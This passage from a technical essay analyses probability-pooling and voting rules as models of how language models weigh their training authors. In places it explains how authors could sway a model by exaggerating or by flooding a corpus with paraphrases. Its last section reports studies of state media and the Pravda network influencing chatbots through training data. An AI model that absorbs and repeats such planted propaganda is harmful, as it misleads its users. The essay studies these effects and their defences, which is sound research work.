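Logarithmic pooling is externally Bayesian but lacks the marginalization property. Merging "unfair" and "expected" into one outcome lowers the pooled probability of "fair" from 0.292 to 0.222, although neither columnist has changed how often they write "fair". This happens because, before normalization, the geometric average for the merged outcome is 0.443, while the separate averages for the two words add up to 0.306.

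Merging "unfair" and "expected" changes the pooled probability of "fair" because A and B disagree about how to divide the remaining probability between the two merged words. When the words are separate, this disagreement lowers their geometric averages. Merging them removes that effect, so the combined outcome gets more probability and "fair" gets less.

A tokenizer performs mergers of this kind. Suppose the third word is "unexpected" instead of "expected", with the same probabilities, and the tokenizer splits both "unfair" and "unexpected" after "un". The first choice is now between "fair" and "un". If a program takes the logarithmic pool at each token, the words have these probabilities:

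| Method | fair | unfair | unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool of whole words | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.416 |
| Logarithmic pool at each token | 0.222 | 0.321 | 0.457 |
| Linear pool, with context weights | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A and B hold mirror-image opinions with equal weight, so together they favour neither "fair" nor "unfair". The difference in the second row comes entirely from how the tokenizer splits the words. The linear pool is the same with either tokenizer.

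The same problem affects longer texts. Suppose someone takes the logarithmic pool of the authors' distributions over whole texts and wants the next token after a context $x$. The answer is

$$Q(y\mid x)\propto Z(xy)\prod_i P_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

where $Z(xy)$ is the total, over every possible way of finishing the text after $xy$, of the geometric average of the authors' probabilities. This factor favours tokens after which the authors agree about the rest of the text. Computing it exactly would mean adding up an astronomical number of continuations. A program that leaves it out and pools one token at a time is using a different rule.

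Only dictatorships have both properties. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, replied that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. That reply is reasonable for a committee, but it doesn't help much with tokenization, where an irrelevant technical choice changes the output.

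*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) denies that marginalization is a virtue. In its example, Mr. X wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors for their probabilities, which also cover whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial hypothesis seriously, Mr. X should ignore that professor's opinion on the residence too. A rule with the marginalization property discards this information because it uses only each professor's overall probability for each state.

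This is a good argument for changing the weights, but not for logarithmic pooling. With fixed weights, the logarithmic pool would nearly rule out the extraterrestrial outcomes but would still give full weight to the eccentric professor's opinion about where a human Nixon would live.

### Which independences survive

Linear pooling made the coin informative about the weather, although Bill and Sue both considered the two independent. Their equal-weight logarithmic pool gives heads a probability of 0.414 and rain 0.555, and the probability of rain stays at 0.555 whether or not the coin lands heads. This is because each person's probability for a combination of outcomes is one factor for the coin times one for the weather, and the geometric average of such products has the same form.

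This works because the coin and the weather together determine the outcome. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, note that logarithmic pooling always preserves independence between two events in this case. It also does so in Lehrer and Wagner's example of four racehorses, because the events "the first or second horse wins" and "the second or third horse wins" together determine the winner. The logarithmic pool of the two people's distributions gives each horse probability 1/4, so each event has probability 1/2 and both together have probability 1/4, as independence requires.

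With more than two questions, the pool can make two of them dependent even though everyone considers them independent. Suppose Bill and Sue also have opinions about whether a match will go ahead. They agree except when the coin lands heads and it rains, in which case Bill gives the match a probability of 0.9 and Sue gives it 0.1. The geometric averages for playing and not playing are then both 0.3 and sum to 0.6, so the combination of heads and rain loses 40% of its weight before rescaling. Although Bill and Sue's opinions about the coin and the weather have not changed, the pooled probability of rain is now 0.43 if the coin lands heads and still 0.555 if it lands tails.

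Pennock and Wellman prove that the logarithmic pool always preserves Markov independences, in which one event is independent of all the other events in the model once the outcomes of some given set of them are known. For example, if everyone agrees that the match and a barbecue each depend only on the weather, the two remain independent given the weather. But if two causes are independent and a third event depends on both, the pool generally makes the causes dependent, as in the case of the match.

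Text rarely meets the condition that preserves independence, because a passage about a court ruling and a bridge also contains many other statements. A logarithmic pool over whole texts could therefore still make the two claims dependent if the authors also disagree about some of those other statements.

### Multiplying opinions that rest on separate evidence

Logarithmic pooling keeps a unanimous opinion unchanged, which is sensible if everyone has the same evidence. Dietrich and List propose *multiplicative pooling* for cases like their climate panel, whose members all reached 0.9 on separate evidence:

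$$P_{\text{mult}}(y)=c\,P_0(y)\,P_1(y)\cdots P_n(y)$$

Here $P_0$ is a fixed distribution and $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With a uniform $P_0$, if two experts each assign 0.9 to one of two outcomes, the group assigns it 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. Pooling A and B gives (0.248, 0.248, 0.503).

The axiom behind this rule is *individualwise Bayesianity*. It requires the same result whether one member updates on new evidence before the opinions are pooled or the group pools first and then updates on that evidence. Multiplicative rules satisfy this because the likelihood of the evidence enters the product once either way. The logarithmic pool raises the likelihood of evidence that only member $i$ has to the power $w_i$, so in a group of ten with equal weights, that evidence would shift the pooled log-odds by only a tenth of the proper amount.

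Dietrich and List also prove that no other rules satisfy the axiom when all the members' probabilities are positive. Let $P_0$ be the pooled distribution when every member has a uniform distribution. The first member can get from a uniform distribution to $P_1$ by updating on evidence whose likelihood for each outcome $y$ is proportional to $P_1(y)$. By the axiom, the pooled distribution must then change from $P_0$ to $P_0P_1$, rescaled. Repeating this for each remaining member gives the formula.

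The right $P_0$ depends on what the members knew in common. Suppose they all started from a prior distribution $p$. Each member's opinion already contains that prior, so the plain product counts it $n$ times. Dietrich and List correct this by making $P_0$ proportional to $1/p^{n-1}$, which gives

$$P_{\text{mult}}(y)\propto p(y)\prod_i\frac{P_i(y)}{p(y)}$$

The group multiplies the shared prior by the change that each member's private evidence produced. If members have different priors because they interpreted the same background evidence differently, Dietrich and List suggest first combining those priors with a logarithmic pool.

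The rule assumes that the experts' private evidence does not overlap and is not correlated. If two experts read the same report, multiplying their opinions counts the report twice. When only some of the experts share a piece of evidence, pooling their opinions requires a more complicated rule.

The next table compares the rules when the weights are fixed and positive and the evidence is graded.

| Property | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
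|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a distribution that everyone shares | yes | yes | no |
| Unaffected by merging other outcomes | yes | no | no |
| Order of pooling and shared evidence is irrelevant | no | yes | no |
| Order of pooling and one member's evidence is irrelevant | no | no | yes |
| One member's zero is a veto | no | yes | yes |
| A and B's pooled probability of "expected" | 0.18 | 0.416 | 0.503 |

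### Which rule describes a corpus

Axioms do not determine which pooling rule gives the right probability in a particular situation. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, instead specify how two sources produce their reports about a yes-or-no question, derive the correct combined probability, and check it in simulations.

Averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. For example, a question about "Cambridge" could refer to the English or the American city. If the answer is yes with probability 0.30 for one city and 0.80 for the other, and the two readings are equally likely, the correct probability of yes is the average, 0.55.

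Multiplying is correct when both sources have evidence about the same case, their evidence is independent given the true answer, and they start from the same prior. Suppose one model is given a picture and another is given the accompanying text, and both start from a probability of 1/2 and arrive at 0.80. Each model's odds are 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94. Averaging would give 0.80.

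If the prior is 0.3, the product needs the same correction as in Dietrich and List's formula, and two reports of 0.80 then combine to 0.97. The uncorrected figure of 0.94 is too low by Tammet and colleagues' own formula because it counts the unfavourable prior twice, although they describe it as too high.

They find narrower conditions under which logarithmic pooling is exact. In one, both sources rely on identical evidence, so their reports already agree. In another, the sources have independent evidence but exaggerate it, for example by reporting odds of 16 to 1 when 4 to 1 would be justified. The equal-weight pool halves each report's log-odds, which corrects this exaggeration exactly.

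A third case, from Pettigrew and Weisberg, involves distributions over an unknown failure rate. If one test run had 12 failures in 20 tasks and another had 18 in 20, the logarithmic pool gives the distribution someone would reach after 15 failures in 20. Multiplying the two distributions gives the one for 30 failures in 40, which is right if the two runs used different tasks.

Accuracy on yes-or-no decisions can hide these differences. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55, logarithmic pooling 0.57 and multiplying 0.63, so all three give the answer "yes". Tammet and colleagues prove that with two reports and equal weights, the three rules always fall on the same side of 1/2. Their result doesn't extend to three outcomes, since "expected" is A and B's most likely word under two of the rules and their least likely under the other.

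A training corpus fits the conditions for averaging. After "The ruling was", either A or B is writing, but it is unknown which, and the next word comes from that person's distribution alone. The author corresponds to the intended city. The correct weights are the context weights, which are the probabilities that each author is the one writing.

A and B would produce a multiplicative pool if they wrote a joint article by each independently proposing a word and printing it only when the proposals matched. They would agree about 6.4% of the time, and the printed words would have the multiplicative pool's frequencies, (0.248, 0.248, 0.503). Real corpora do contain jointly approved statements, but such a statement enters the training data as text by one more author, whose distribution the model averages with everyone else's.

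Averaging may be wrong when the goal is instead to infer something about the world. Suppose ten authors have independent evidence about a yes-or-no question, and each starts at a probability of 1/2 and arrives at 0.6. Multiplying their probabilities and renormalizing gives 0.98, while the linear pool stays at 0.6. If all ten had read the same article, though, 0.6 would be right and 0.98 far too high. Authors in a corpus often quote, copy and learn from one another, so neither fully independent nor fully shared evidence describes them well.

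### Reward training with averaged rewards

Logarithmic pooling does arise at a later stage of language model training. Developers often train a model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving away from the model they started with. For one context, with starting distribution $f_0$, reward $r(y)$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the model maximises

$$\sum_y r(y)f(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,f_0)$$

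The trained model is the first argument of this divergence, whereas in cross-entropy training it is the second. The maximum is at $f(y)\propto f_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the optimal model multiplies each token's starting probability by a factor that depends on the token's reward.

Dütting and colleagues apply this to their advertisers. Every advertiser starts from the same fine-tuned model but has a different reward function $r_i$, and training on that reward alone would produce the model $f_i$. Suppose developers instead train one model on the average of the rewards, weighted by the bids. Proposition 4.3 shows that this model minimises the weighted average of $\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,f_i)$, and Lemma 4.4 identifies the minimiser as the logarithmic pool of the $f_i$. With weights $w_i$ that sum to one, the reason is visible in a single line:

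$$f_0(y)\,e^{\sum_i w_ir_i(y)/\beta}=\prod_i\Big(f_0(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}\Big)^{w_i}$$

Suppose the starting model outputs A and B's linear pool, (0.41, 0.41, 0.18), and $\beta=1$. Training with rewards of 0.67 for "fair", −3.02 for "unfair" and zero for "expected" would turn it into a copy of A. Swapping the first two rewards would turn it into a copy of B. Averaging the two sets of rewards gives −1.18 for both adjectives and zero for "expected", and training on this average gives (0.292, 0.292, 0.416), the logarithmic pool. "Expected" gains even though its reward is zero in both sets, because each set penalises the other columnist's adjective much more than it rewards the columnist's own.

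Adding the rewards instead of averaging them gives (0.151, 0.151, 0.698). This is Dietrich and List's multiplicative pool, with the starting model as the shared prior. Adding treats each person's reward as separate evidence, while averaging keeps the total strength of the rewards fixed.

The result describes the exact optimum and requires that everyone start from the same model with the same penalty. In practice, developers often fit one reward model to many people's choices between responses, and the fitted reward need not equal the average of those people's rewards. If the reward applies to whole responses, the logarithmic pool is also over whole responses, so the next-token probabilities include the factor $Z(xy)$.

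Dütting and colleagues also pooled two prompted models logarithmically, one token at a time. With a fictitious airline and resort, the logarithmic pool mentioned both companies only when the airline's weight was 0.45 or 0.5, whereas the linear pool mentioned both at every weight they tried from 0.4 to 0.75. With the competing resort and hotel, the linear pool produced mixed names such as "Gamma Resort" but the logarithmic pool did not, plausibly because each model gave the wrong name a very low probability. But they show only one advertisement for each setting, so this is weak evidence of a general difference.

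### Whether every member can gain

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* examines when every member of a pool benefits from joining it. It defines member $i$'s welfare under a distribution $Q$ as the expected value of $\log P_i(y)$, where $P_i$ is the member's own distribution and $y$ is drawn from $Q$. A member gains if its welfare is higher under the pool than under $P_i$. This compares how likely the member considers the outcomes drawn from each distribution, and does not measure how well the pool predicts the member's text.

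Under this definition, a linear pool can never make one member better off without making another worse off. A short calculation shows why. The weighted average of the members' gains is

$$-\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,\bar P)-\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\,\|\,P_i)$$

This is negative unless all members with positive weight hold the same distribution. A and B each lose 1.44 under their equal-weight linear pool.

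A logarithmic pool of two different members can't benefit both if there are only two outcomes, because its probabilities always lie between theirs. With three or more outcomes, all members can gain. Suppose two authors both write "expected" 90% of the time. One writes "fair" 9% of the time and "unfair" 1%, and the other does the reverse. Their equal-weight logarithmic pool gives "expected" a probability of 0.9375 and the other two words 0.03125 each. This raises each author's welfare from −0.358 to −0.318. The linear pool, which gives "expected" 0.90 and the other two words 0.05 each, would lower it to −0.445.

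The paper constructs similar examples for any number of members and any weights, unless one member has all the weight. In these examples, the members share a favourite but each has a different second choice. The paper also proves that the members of some sets cannot all gain, whatever their weights. A and B are such a pair. Each loses 1.36 under the equal-weight logarithmic pool, and no single distribution could make both better off.

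These theorems depend heavily on the definition of welfare. The two authors who like "expected" gain because the pool uses their shared favourite more often than either of them does. By the same measure, they would gain even more if the pool always used that word. This measure may be reasonable for agents whose probabilities represent what they want to happen, which is how the paper interprets them. It is less reasonable for authors, since someone who writes "expected" 90% of the time may well want to use other words the other 10%.

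The paper also observes that adding logits inside a network corresponds to logarithmic pooling, because a softmax turns sums of logits into products. The output can still be a linear pool, since a network's internal components need not correspond to authors. If a network stored A and B as separate components and averaged their logits, it would output their logarithmic pool, and its expected loss on their text would be 0.127 higher than the linear pool's. Cross-entropy training would therefore push the network away from that average.

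## Voting axioms: sampling from the pool as drawing an author at random

Sampling at temperature 1 picks each token with the probability the model gives it. If the model is optimal, this is equivalent to drawing one author at random according to the authors' weights and letting that author write the whole text. Voting theorists call this procedure a *random dictatorship* because one randomly drawn voter decides the outcome. Many of their results about it also apply to language models, though some depend on assumptions that authors don't meet.

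### One author per text

An optimal model gives a complete text $z$ the probability $\sum_i d_iP_i(z)$, where $d_i$ is author $i$'s document share and $P_i(z)$ is the probability that author $i$ writes $z$. A lottery that draws author $i$ with probability $d_i$ and then has that author write a text produces $z$ with the same probability. If sampling starts from a prompt $x$, the context weights $w_i(x)$ replace the document shares.

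Each sampled token shifts the context weights towards the authors most likely to have written it, although the program never picks an author. Once it has sampled "fair" after "The ruling was", the rest of the text mostly follows columnist A.

The program draws one author to write the whole text. If it drew a new author for each claim, the pool's correlation between calling the ruling fair and calling the bridge ugly would disappear. Merging finished models with fixed weights is like drawing a new author for every token, which is how the advertising auction produced a "Gamma Resort".

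*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies random dictatorship to the question of whose wishes an AI system should follow. A lottery draws one person with probability proportional to their weight and deploys the model with that person's ideal impact. The paper proves that a single model can give everyone the same welfare as this lottery exactly when some parameter setting achieves the weighted average of the ideal impacts. For a language model, the corresponding condition is that the network can output the pool.

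The same paper proves that the best possible model can be better than any random dictatorship by an unlimited factor. For example, suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite option that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. A random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, for a total value of 1, while the compromise has a total value of 99.

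### Gibbard's theorem

In 1977 Allan Gibbard proved that when voters rank three or more options without ties, random dictatorships are the only lottery-based voting rules that are both unanimous and strategyproof. A lottery-based rule turns the voters' rankings into a lottery over the options. It is *unanimous* if an option that everyone ranks first is certain to win, and *strategyproof* if no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking.

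The outcome is a lottery, so we need to define what a voter could "gain" from voting dishonestly. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026) use stochastic dominance in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*. For any cut-off in a voter's true ranking, the chance that the chosen option is above the cut-off must be at least as high with an honest ballot as with any dishonest one.

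A random dictatorship passes this test because a ballot matters only if its voter is drawn. The ballot's first choice then wins, so the voter should name their true favourite. The draw can use any fixed weights, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) points out that only equal weights treat all voters equally.

The theorem fails without the unanimity assumption. Suppose a rule draws a voter at random and picks that voter's first choice with probability 2/3 and second choice with probability 1/3. Voters still have no reason to lie, but an option that everyone ranks first wins only two-thirds of the time.

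The ban on ties matters too, because a voter with several favourites doesn't settle the outcome. One solution is to draw the voters in random order and let each narrow down the options that earlier voters left tied. This method is still strategyproof, and it never picks an option that everyone likes less than another. But the 2015 paper shows that no strategyproof extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is efficient in the stronger sense that no other lottery is better for someone and at least as good for everyone.

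Karmokar and colleagues extend Gibbard's result to committees that choose a shortlist, from which a later procedure picks the winner. If voters can have their own views about which shortlisted option is likely to win, the only unanimous and strategyproof rules are still random dictatorships. If voters instead consider all shortlisted options equally likely to win, other rules also qualify, such as drawing two voters and shortlisting both of their favourites.

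The analogy with language models is strained because authors submit samples of their writing instead of rankings. An author drawn by the lottery doesn't always write their most common word. If every author writes "fair" 80% of the time, so does the optimal model, whereas Gibbard's unanimity would require it to write "fair" every time. In this respect, sampling from the model is more like the rule that sometimes picks a voter's second choice.

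Another difference is that Gibbard's weights are fixed before anyone votes, while an author's weight depends on how much they write and in which contexts. Someone who wants to influence what a model writes about court rulings can write about them more often, and the theorem does not rule this out.

### Testing the axioms

The next table shows whether the linear pool satisfies each of the main voting axioms. All authors have equal weight after "The ruling was" unless an example gives other weights. C and D are the two columnists who write "fair", "unfair" and "expected" with probabilities 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18.

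| Axiom | Requirement | Holds? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Renaming the options only renames the results | yes | If A has three quarters of the weight and both columnists swap "fair" and "unfair", (0.605, 0.215, 0.18) becomes (0.215, 0.605, 0.18) |
| Unanimity | The pool keeps a distribution that everyone shares | yes | C and D's pool is (0.41, 0.41, 0.18) |
| Monotonicity | More support for an option never lowers its probability | yes | If A writes "fair" 90% of the time instead of 80%, its pooled probability rises from 0.41 to 0.46 |
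| Reinforcement | If two groups get the same result, so does their union | yes | Merging A and B's corpus with C and D's leaves the pool at (0.41, 0.41, 0.18) |
| Participation | Nobody does better by staying away | yes | "Fair" has a probability of 0.02 with B alone and 0.41 once A joins, which is closer to A's 0.80 |
| Proportionality | If everyone backs a single option, each option's probability equals its share of supporters | yes | If six authors always write "fair", three "unfair" and one "expected", the pool is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
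| Independence of clones among options | Adding a variant of one option leaves the others alone | yes | If B replaces half of their uses of "unfair" with "unjust", "fair" stays at 0.41 |
| Anonymity between people | Swapping two people's opinions changes nothing | no | If A has three quarters of the weight, swapping A's and B's habits moves "fair" from 0.605 to 0.215 |
| Independence of clones among voters | Copies of a voter add no influence | no | If the corpus contains A's text nine times and B's once, "fair" rises from 0.41 to 0.722 |

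Anonymity does hold between tokens. Each occurrence of a token in a given context counts equally, so changing the bylines in the corpus would not change the optimal model.

*Settling the Score* (2023) studies similar axioms for dividing a budget, where each voter proposes a complete division. It finds that averaging satisfies reinforcement and participation. With at least four options, averaging is also the only continuous and anonymous rule that combines the proposals option by option and keeps any share that everyone agrees on.

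Proportionality is close to a goal some researchers have set for AI systems. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, and suggests training on more text from that population as one way to achieve this.

### More weight always helps

Participation compares having some weight with having none. Dütting and colleagues prove a more general result about advertisers who bid for influence over a shared text. They assume that an advertiser prefers one distribution to another if the first gives every token a probability that is at least as close to the advertiser's own and on the same side of it. An advertiser whose own distribution is (0.6, 0.4) prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), but the assumption doesn't rank (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8, 0.2). They call a pooling rule monotone if a higher bid always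 gives the advertiser a distribution it likes at least as much.

The linear rule is monotone. If an advertiser's weight rises from $w$ to $w'$, the difference between the pool and the advertiser's distribution is multiplied by $(1-w')/(1-w)$ for every token, so it shrinks.

The logarithmic rule lacks this property. Suppose one advertiser's distribution is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the other's is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If the first advertiser bids almost nothing, the first token's probability is about 0.5, which is what both advertisers want. If the first advertiser raises its bid to match the other's, the pool becomes (0.556, 0.222, 0.222), which moves the first token's probability away from 0.5.

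Dütting and colleagues use monotonicity to set payments. If the rule is monotone, they can arrange the random draw so that raising a bid changes the token at most once, and only to a token whose probability the advertiser wants to increase. The advertiser pays only if its bid changed the token, and the price is the lowest bid that would have changed it.

An author can gain influence by writing more text, as a bidder can by bidding higher. If an author writes more in the same style, the optimal probability of every token moves closer to the author's frequency for that token, in every context the author uses. Copies of voters are a problem for the same reason.

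### Copies of options and copies of voters

In voting theory, clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for how a voting rule treats them. *Cloning-consistency* requires the other options' probabilities to stay the same however many clones there are. *Composition-consistency* also requires the clones to divide their probability as they would in a vote between them alone.

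A random dictatorship meets only the first of these axioms. Suppose two voters rank "fair" first, then "unfair", then "unjust". A third ranks them "unfair", "unjust", "fair", and a fourth "unjust", "unfair", "fair". With equal weights, "fair" gets 1/2 and the other words get 1/4 each. But three of the four voters prefer "unfair" to "unjust", so composition-consistency would split the clones' combined 1/2 in the ratio 3 to 1, giving "unfair" 3/8 and "unjust" 1/8. The random dictatorship uses only first choices, so it ignores the first two voters' preference for "unfair" over "unjust". Text has a similar limitation, since someone who nearly always writes "fair" gives little evidence of which criticism they would prefer.

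Brandl and Brandt prove that, under some basic conditions, only one rule satisfies both composition-consistency and a weak form of reinforcement. This rule, called *maximal lotteries*, chooses a lottery that no single option beats. For any alternative, at least as many voters on average prefer the option drawn as prefer the alternative.

Maximal lotteries would be hard to apply to a corpus because they need every voter's opinion on every pair of options. They are also not proportional. If 51 of 100 voters prefer "fair" to "unfair" and those are the only options, a maximal lottery always picks "fair", whereas a random dictatorship picks "unfair" 49% of the time. And since maximal lotteries are unanimous but are not a random dictatorship, Gibbard's theorem implies that voters can sometimes gain by lying.

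Copies of voters matter more for training. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies news feeds in which people post many versions of one message. If every post has equal weight, someone who adds $\ell$ similar posts to a feed of $n$ posts gets a share $\ell/(n+\ell)$ of the total weight, which approaches one as $\ell$ grows. Deduplication removes exact copies and close matches, but a language model can easily rephrase a message in thousands of ways, with no clear line between a copy and an independent post.

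Berriaud and colleagues therefore base each post's weight on its distance from the others. They choose a radius and link every pair of posts closer together than that. Posts with the same neighbours, counting each post as its own neighbour, form a group. Each group gets the same total weight, split equally among its posts. They then average each post's weight over all radii from zero to a maximum.

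Suppose a feed has one post by A and one by B, and the two are farther apart than the maximum radius. B's supporters then add 998 paraphrases of B's post. All the posts on B's side are within a hundredth of the maximum radius of one another. Weighting each post equally would give B's side 99.9% of the weight. The new method, with equal weight on all radii, treats B's side as a single group at 99% of the radii and gives it half the weight there. Even if B's side got all the weight at the smallest radii, its total share would be at most 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1, or 50.5%, and more paraphrases would not raise this limit.

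The method can't distinguish copying from genuine agreement. If six of ten people sincerely write nearly the same sentence and the other four write a very different one, each sentence gets about half the weight, rather than weight proportional to the number of people who wrote it. Reliable records of who wrote each text would help, but web pages seldom provide them.

### Why exaggeration can work

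Random dictatorship is strategyproof, yet averaging is easy to manipulate. Suppose two authors have equal weight, and their ideal probabilities for "fair" are 0.6 and 0.2. If both use the word at those rates, the pool gives "fair" 0.4. If the first author writes "fair" every time, the pool gives (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, which is that author's ideal. This seems to contradict Gibbard's theorem, since sampling from the average is the same as drawing an author at random.

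The two results don't contradict each other because they assume different preferences. Gibbard's voters care about which option the lottery draws. A voter who prefers "fair" to "unfair" in this sense wants "fair" with probability 1, because any other lottery sometimes draws "unfair". Their honest report is already 1.0, so they cannot exaggerate it. An author whose ideal is 0.6 cares about the distribution itself, perhaps because they want readers to see both views, and no ranking of the two words can express that preference.

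Preferences about distributions are harder to define. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) notes that some studies assume people want the pooled belief to be close to their own. Those studies must choose a measure of closeness, and they don't specify what decision the group will make with the pooled belief.

Strategyproofness in Gibbard's sense also gives authors no reason to keep writing as they naturally do. A random dictatorship encourages voters to name their favourite option honestly. If columnist A wants the model to write "fair" as often as possible after "The ruling was", that means always writing "fair" there, although A naturally uses other words 20% of the time. Doing so would raise the pooled probability of "fair" from 0.41 to 0.51.

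In a linear pool, an author's weight limits how far exaggeration can move the pool. With 1% of the weight, an author who always writes "fair" can raise a pool of 0.20 only to 0.208. Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, proves that anyone with some but not all of the weight can move a logarithmic pool exactly to their own ideal, because log-probabilities have no lower bound. To move that pool from 0.20 to 0.60 with 1% of the weight, the author would have to give the other word a probability of about $10^{-77}$. An author could not express so small a probability through ordinary writing, but a model that submits its probabilities directly could.

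### Median rules and what they cost

Economists have designed rules that prevent this kind of exaggeration. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, consider voters who each propose how to divide a budget and want the result as close as possible to their proposal. The distance between two divisions is the sum of the absolute differences between their shares.

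With two options, taking a median removes the incentive to exaggerate. The *uniform phantom* rule adds $n+1$ imaginary voters to the $n$ real ones, spaces their proposals evenly from 0 to 1, and takes the median of all the proposals. For the two authors with ideals of 0.6 and 0.2, the imaginary proposals are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the median is 0.5. If the first author reports 1.0 instead of 0.6, the median is still 0.5. In general, a voter whose ideal is above the median cannot raise the median by reporting a higher number, and reporting a number below the median can only move the median further from that ideal. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a voter whose ideal is below the median.

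Freeman and colleagues show that with two options, the uniform phantom rule is the only continuous and anonymous rule that is both strategyproof and proportional. Its result can differ from the average, which is 0.4 in this example. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) shows that no strategyproof rule for two options has a smaller worst-case distance from the average than it does. The difference can still be 25 percentage points. If two voters' ideals are 0.5 and 0, the rule returns 0.5 instead of 0.25.

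With three or more options, separate medians may not sum to one, so Freeman and colleagues raise the imaginary proposals until the medians do. Their *independent markets* rule spaces these proposals evenly between 0 and a rising upper limit. For A and B, the proposals stop at 0, 0.41 and 0.82, which gives medians of (0.41, 0.41, 0.18). The linear pool happens to give the same result, but if A exaggerates by claiming to write "fair" every time, the linear pool moves to (0.51, 0.40, 0.09) while the independent markets result doesn't change.

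Another strategyproof rule picks the division with the smallest total distance from all the proposals, but it ignores minorities. If 100 voters want the whole budget to go to one project and 99 want it to go to another, the first project gets all of it.

*Settling the Score* reports that averaging can be inefficient by the same measure of distance. Suppose three authors write (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0, 0.4, 0.6) and (0, 0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Changing it to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) halves the second author's distance from 0.4 to 0.2 and leaves the others' distances at 1.0 and 0.8. Pettigrew's theorem shows that no change can improve on the average for everyone when strictly proper scores measure accuracy.

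| Rule | Strategyproof | Proportional | Never improvable for one voter without harming another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | no | yes | no |
| Smallest total distance | yes | no | yes |
| Independent markets | yes | yes | no |

Freeman and colleagues prove that no rule in their family of moving medians has all three properties. Ordinary language model training also can't use median rules, because they require each author's distribution separately. Median rules assume a fixed set of voters, so they don't stop someone from publishing under many names.

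Feys proves that with at least three outcomes and two people, no pool can be externally Bayesian, unanimous, anonymous, continuous, nondegenerate and strategyproof. Feys measures closeness by the Aitchison distance, which compares the logarithms of the ratios between probabilities. The proof first shows that all the conditions except strategyproofness force the pool to be logarithmic, then uses the exaggeration described above to show that a logarithmic pool is not strategyproof.

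The first step relies on Genest's additional technical conditions, which the theorem does not list, and without them the conclusion is false. Suppose an odd number of people pool their probabilities for three words, "fair", "unfair" and "expected". Writing each word for its probability, they could set the pool's log(fair/unfair) to the median of their own values, and do the same separately for log((fair × unfair)/expected²). Shared evidence shifts everyone's values, and therefore the medians, by the same amounts, so the pool is externally Bayesian. Nobody can bring either median closer to their own value by lying. Because the two quantities are at right angles in Aitchison geometry, nobody can reduce the total distance between the pool and their own probabilities by lying either. This rule meets every listed condition, although it treats "expected" differently from the other two words.

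Feys finds no conflict when there are only two outcomes. For example, the ordinary median of an odd number of forecasts is both externally Bayesian and strategyproof.

### Publishing in bulk to sway models

Besides exaggerating, authors can gain influence by publishing more. Governments already publish a lot of news, mostly to influence people. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies indicating that this news also affects models through their training data.

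Waight and colleagues report a study in which models wrote more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though they acknowledge that this is only a correlation. They also report other studies in which commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made a model more favourable to the Chinese government.

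Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. State media made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but the share of state media pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. These figures apply the 2025 classifications of outlets to every year. Under the 2022 classifications, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

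The sharp rise since late 2024 happened mainly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. Their page counts fell several-fold, while those of state-controlled outlets changed much less. Publishers who opt out this way give up their own weight and increase everyone else's, including that of state-controlled outlets.

State media have much more weight in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the corpus. Controlled outlets supply 58.5% of those, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages.

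The best-known campaign that seems to target models directly is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network's roughly 150 websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly repeating Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

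Evidence that it worked is mixed. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. UTS (2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference.

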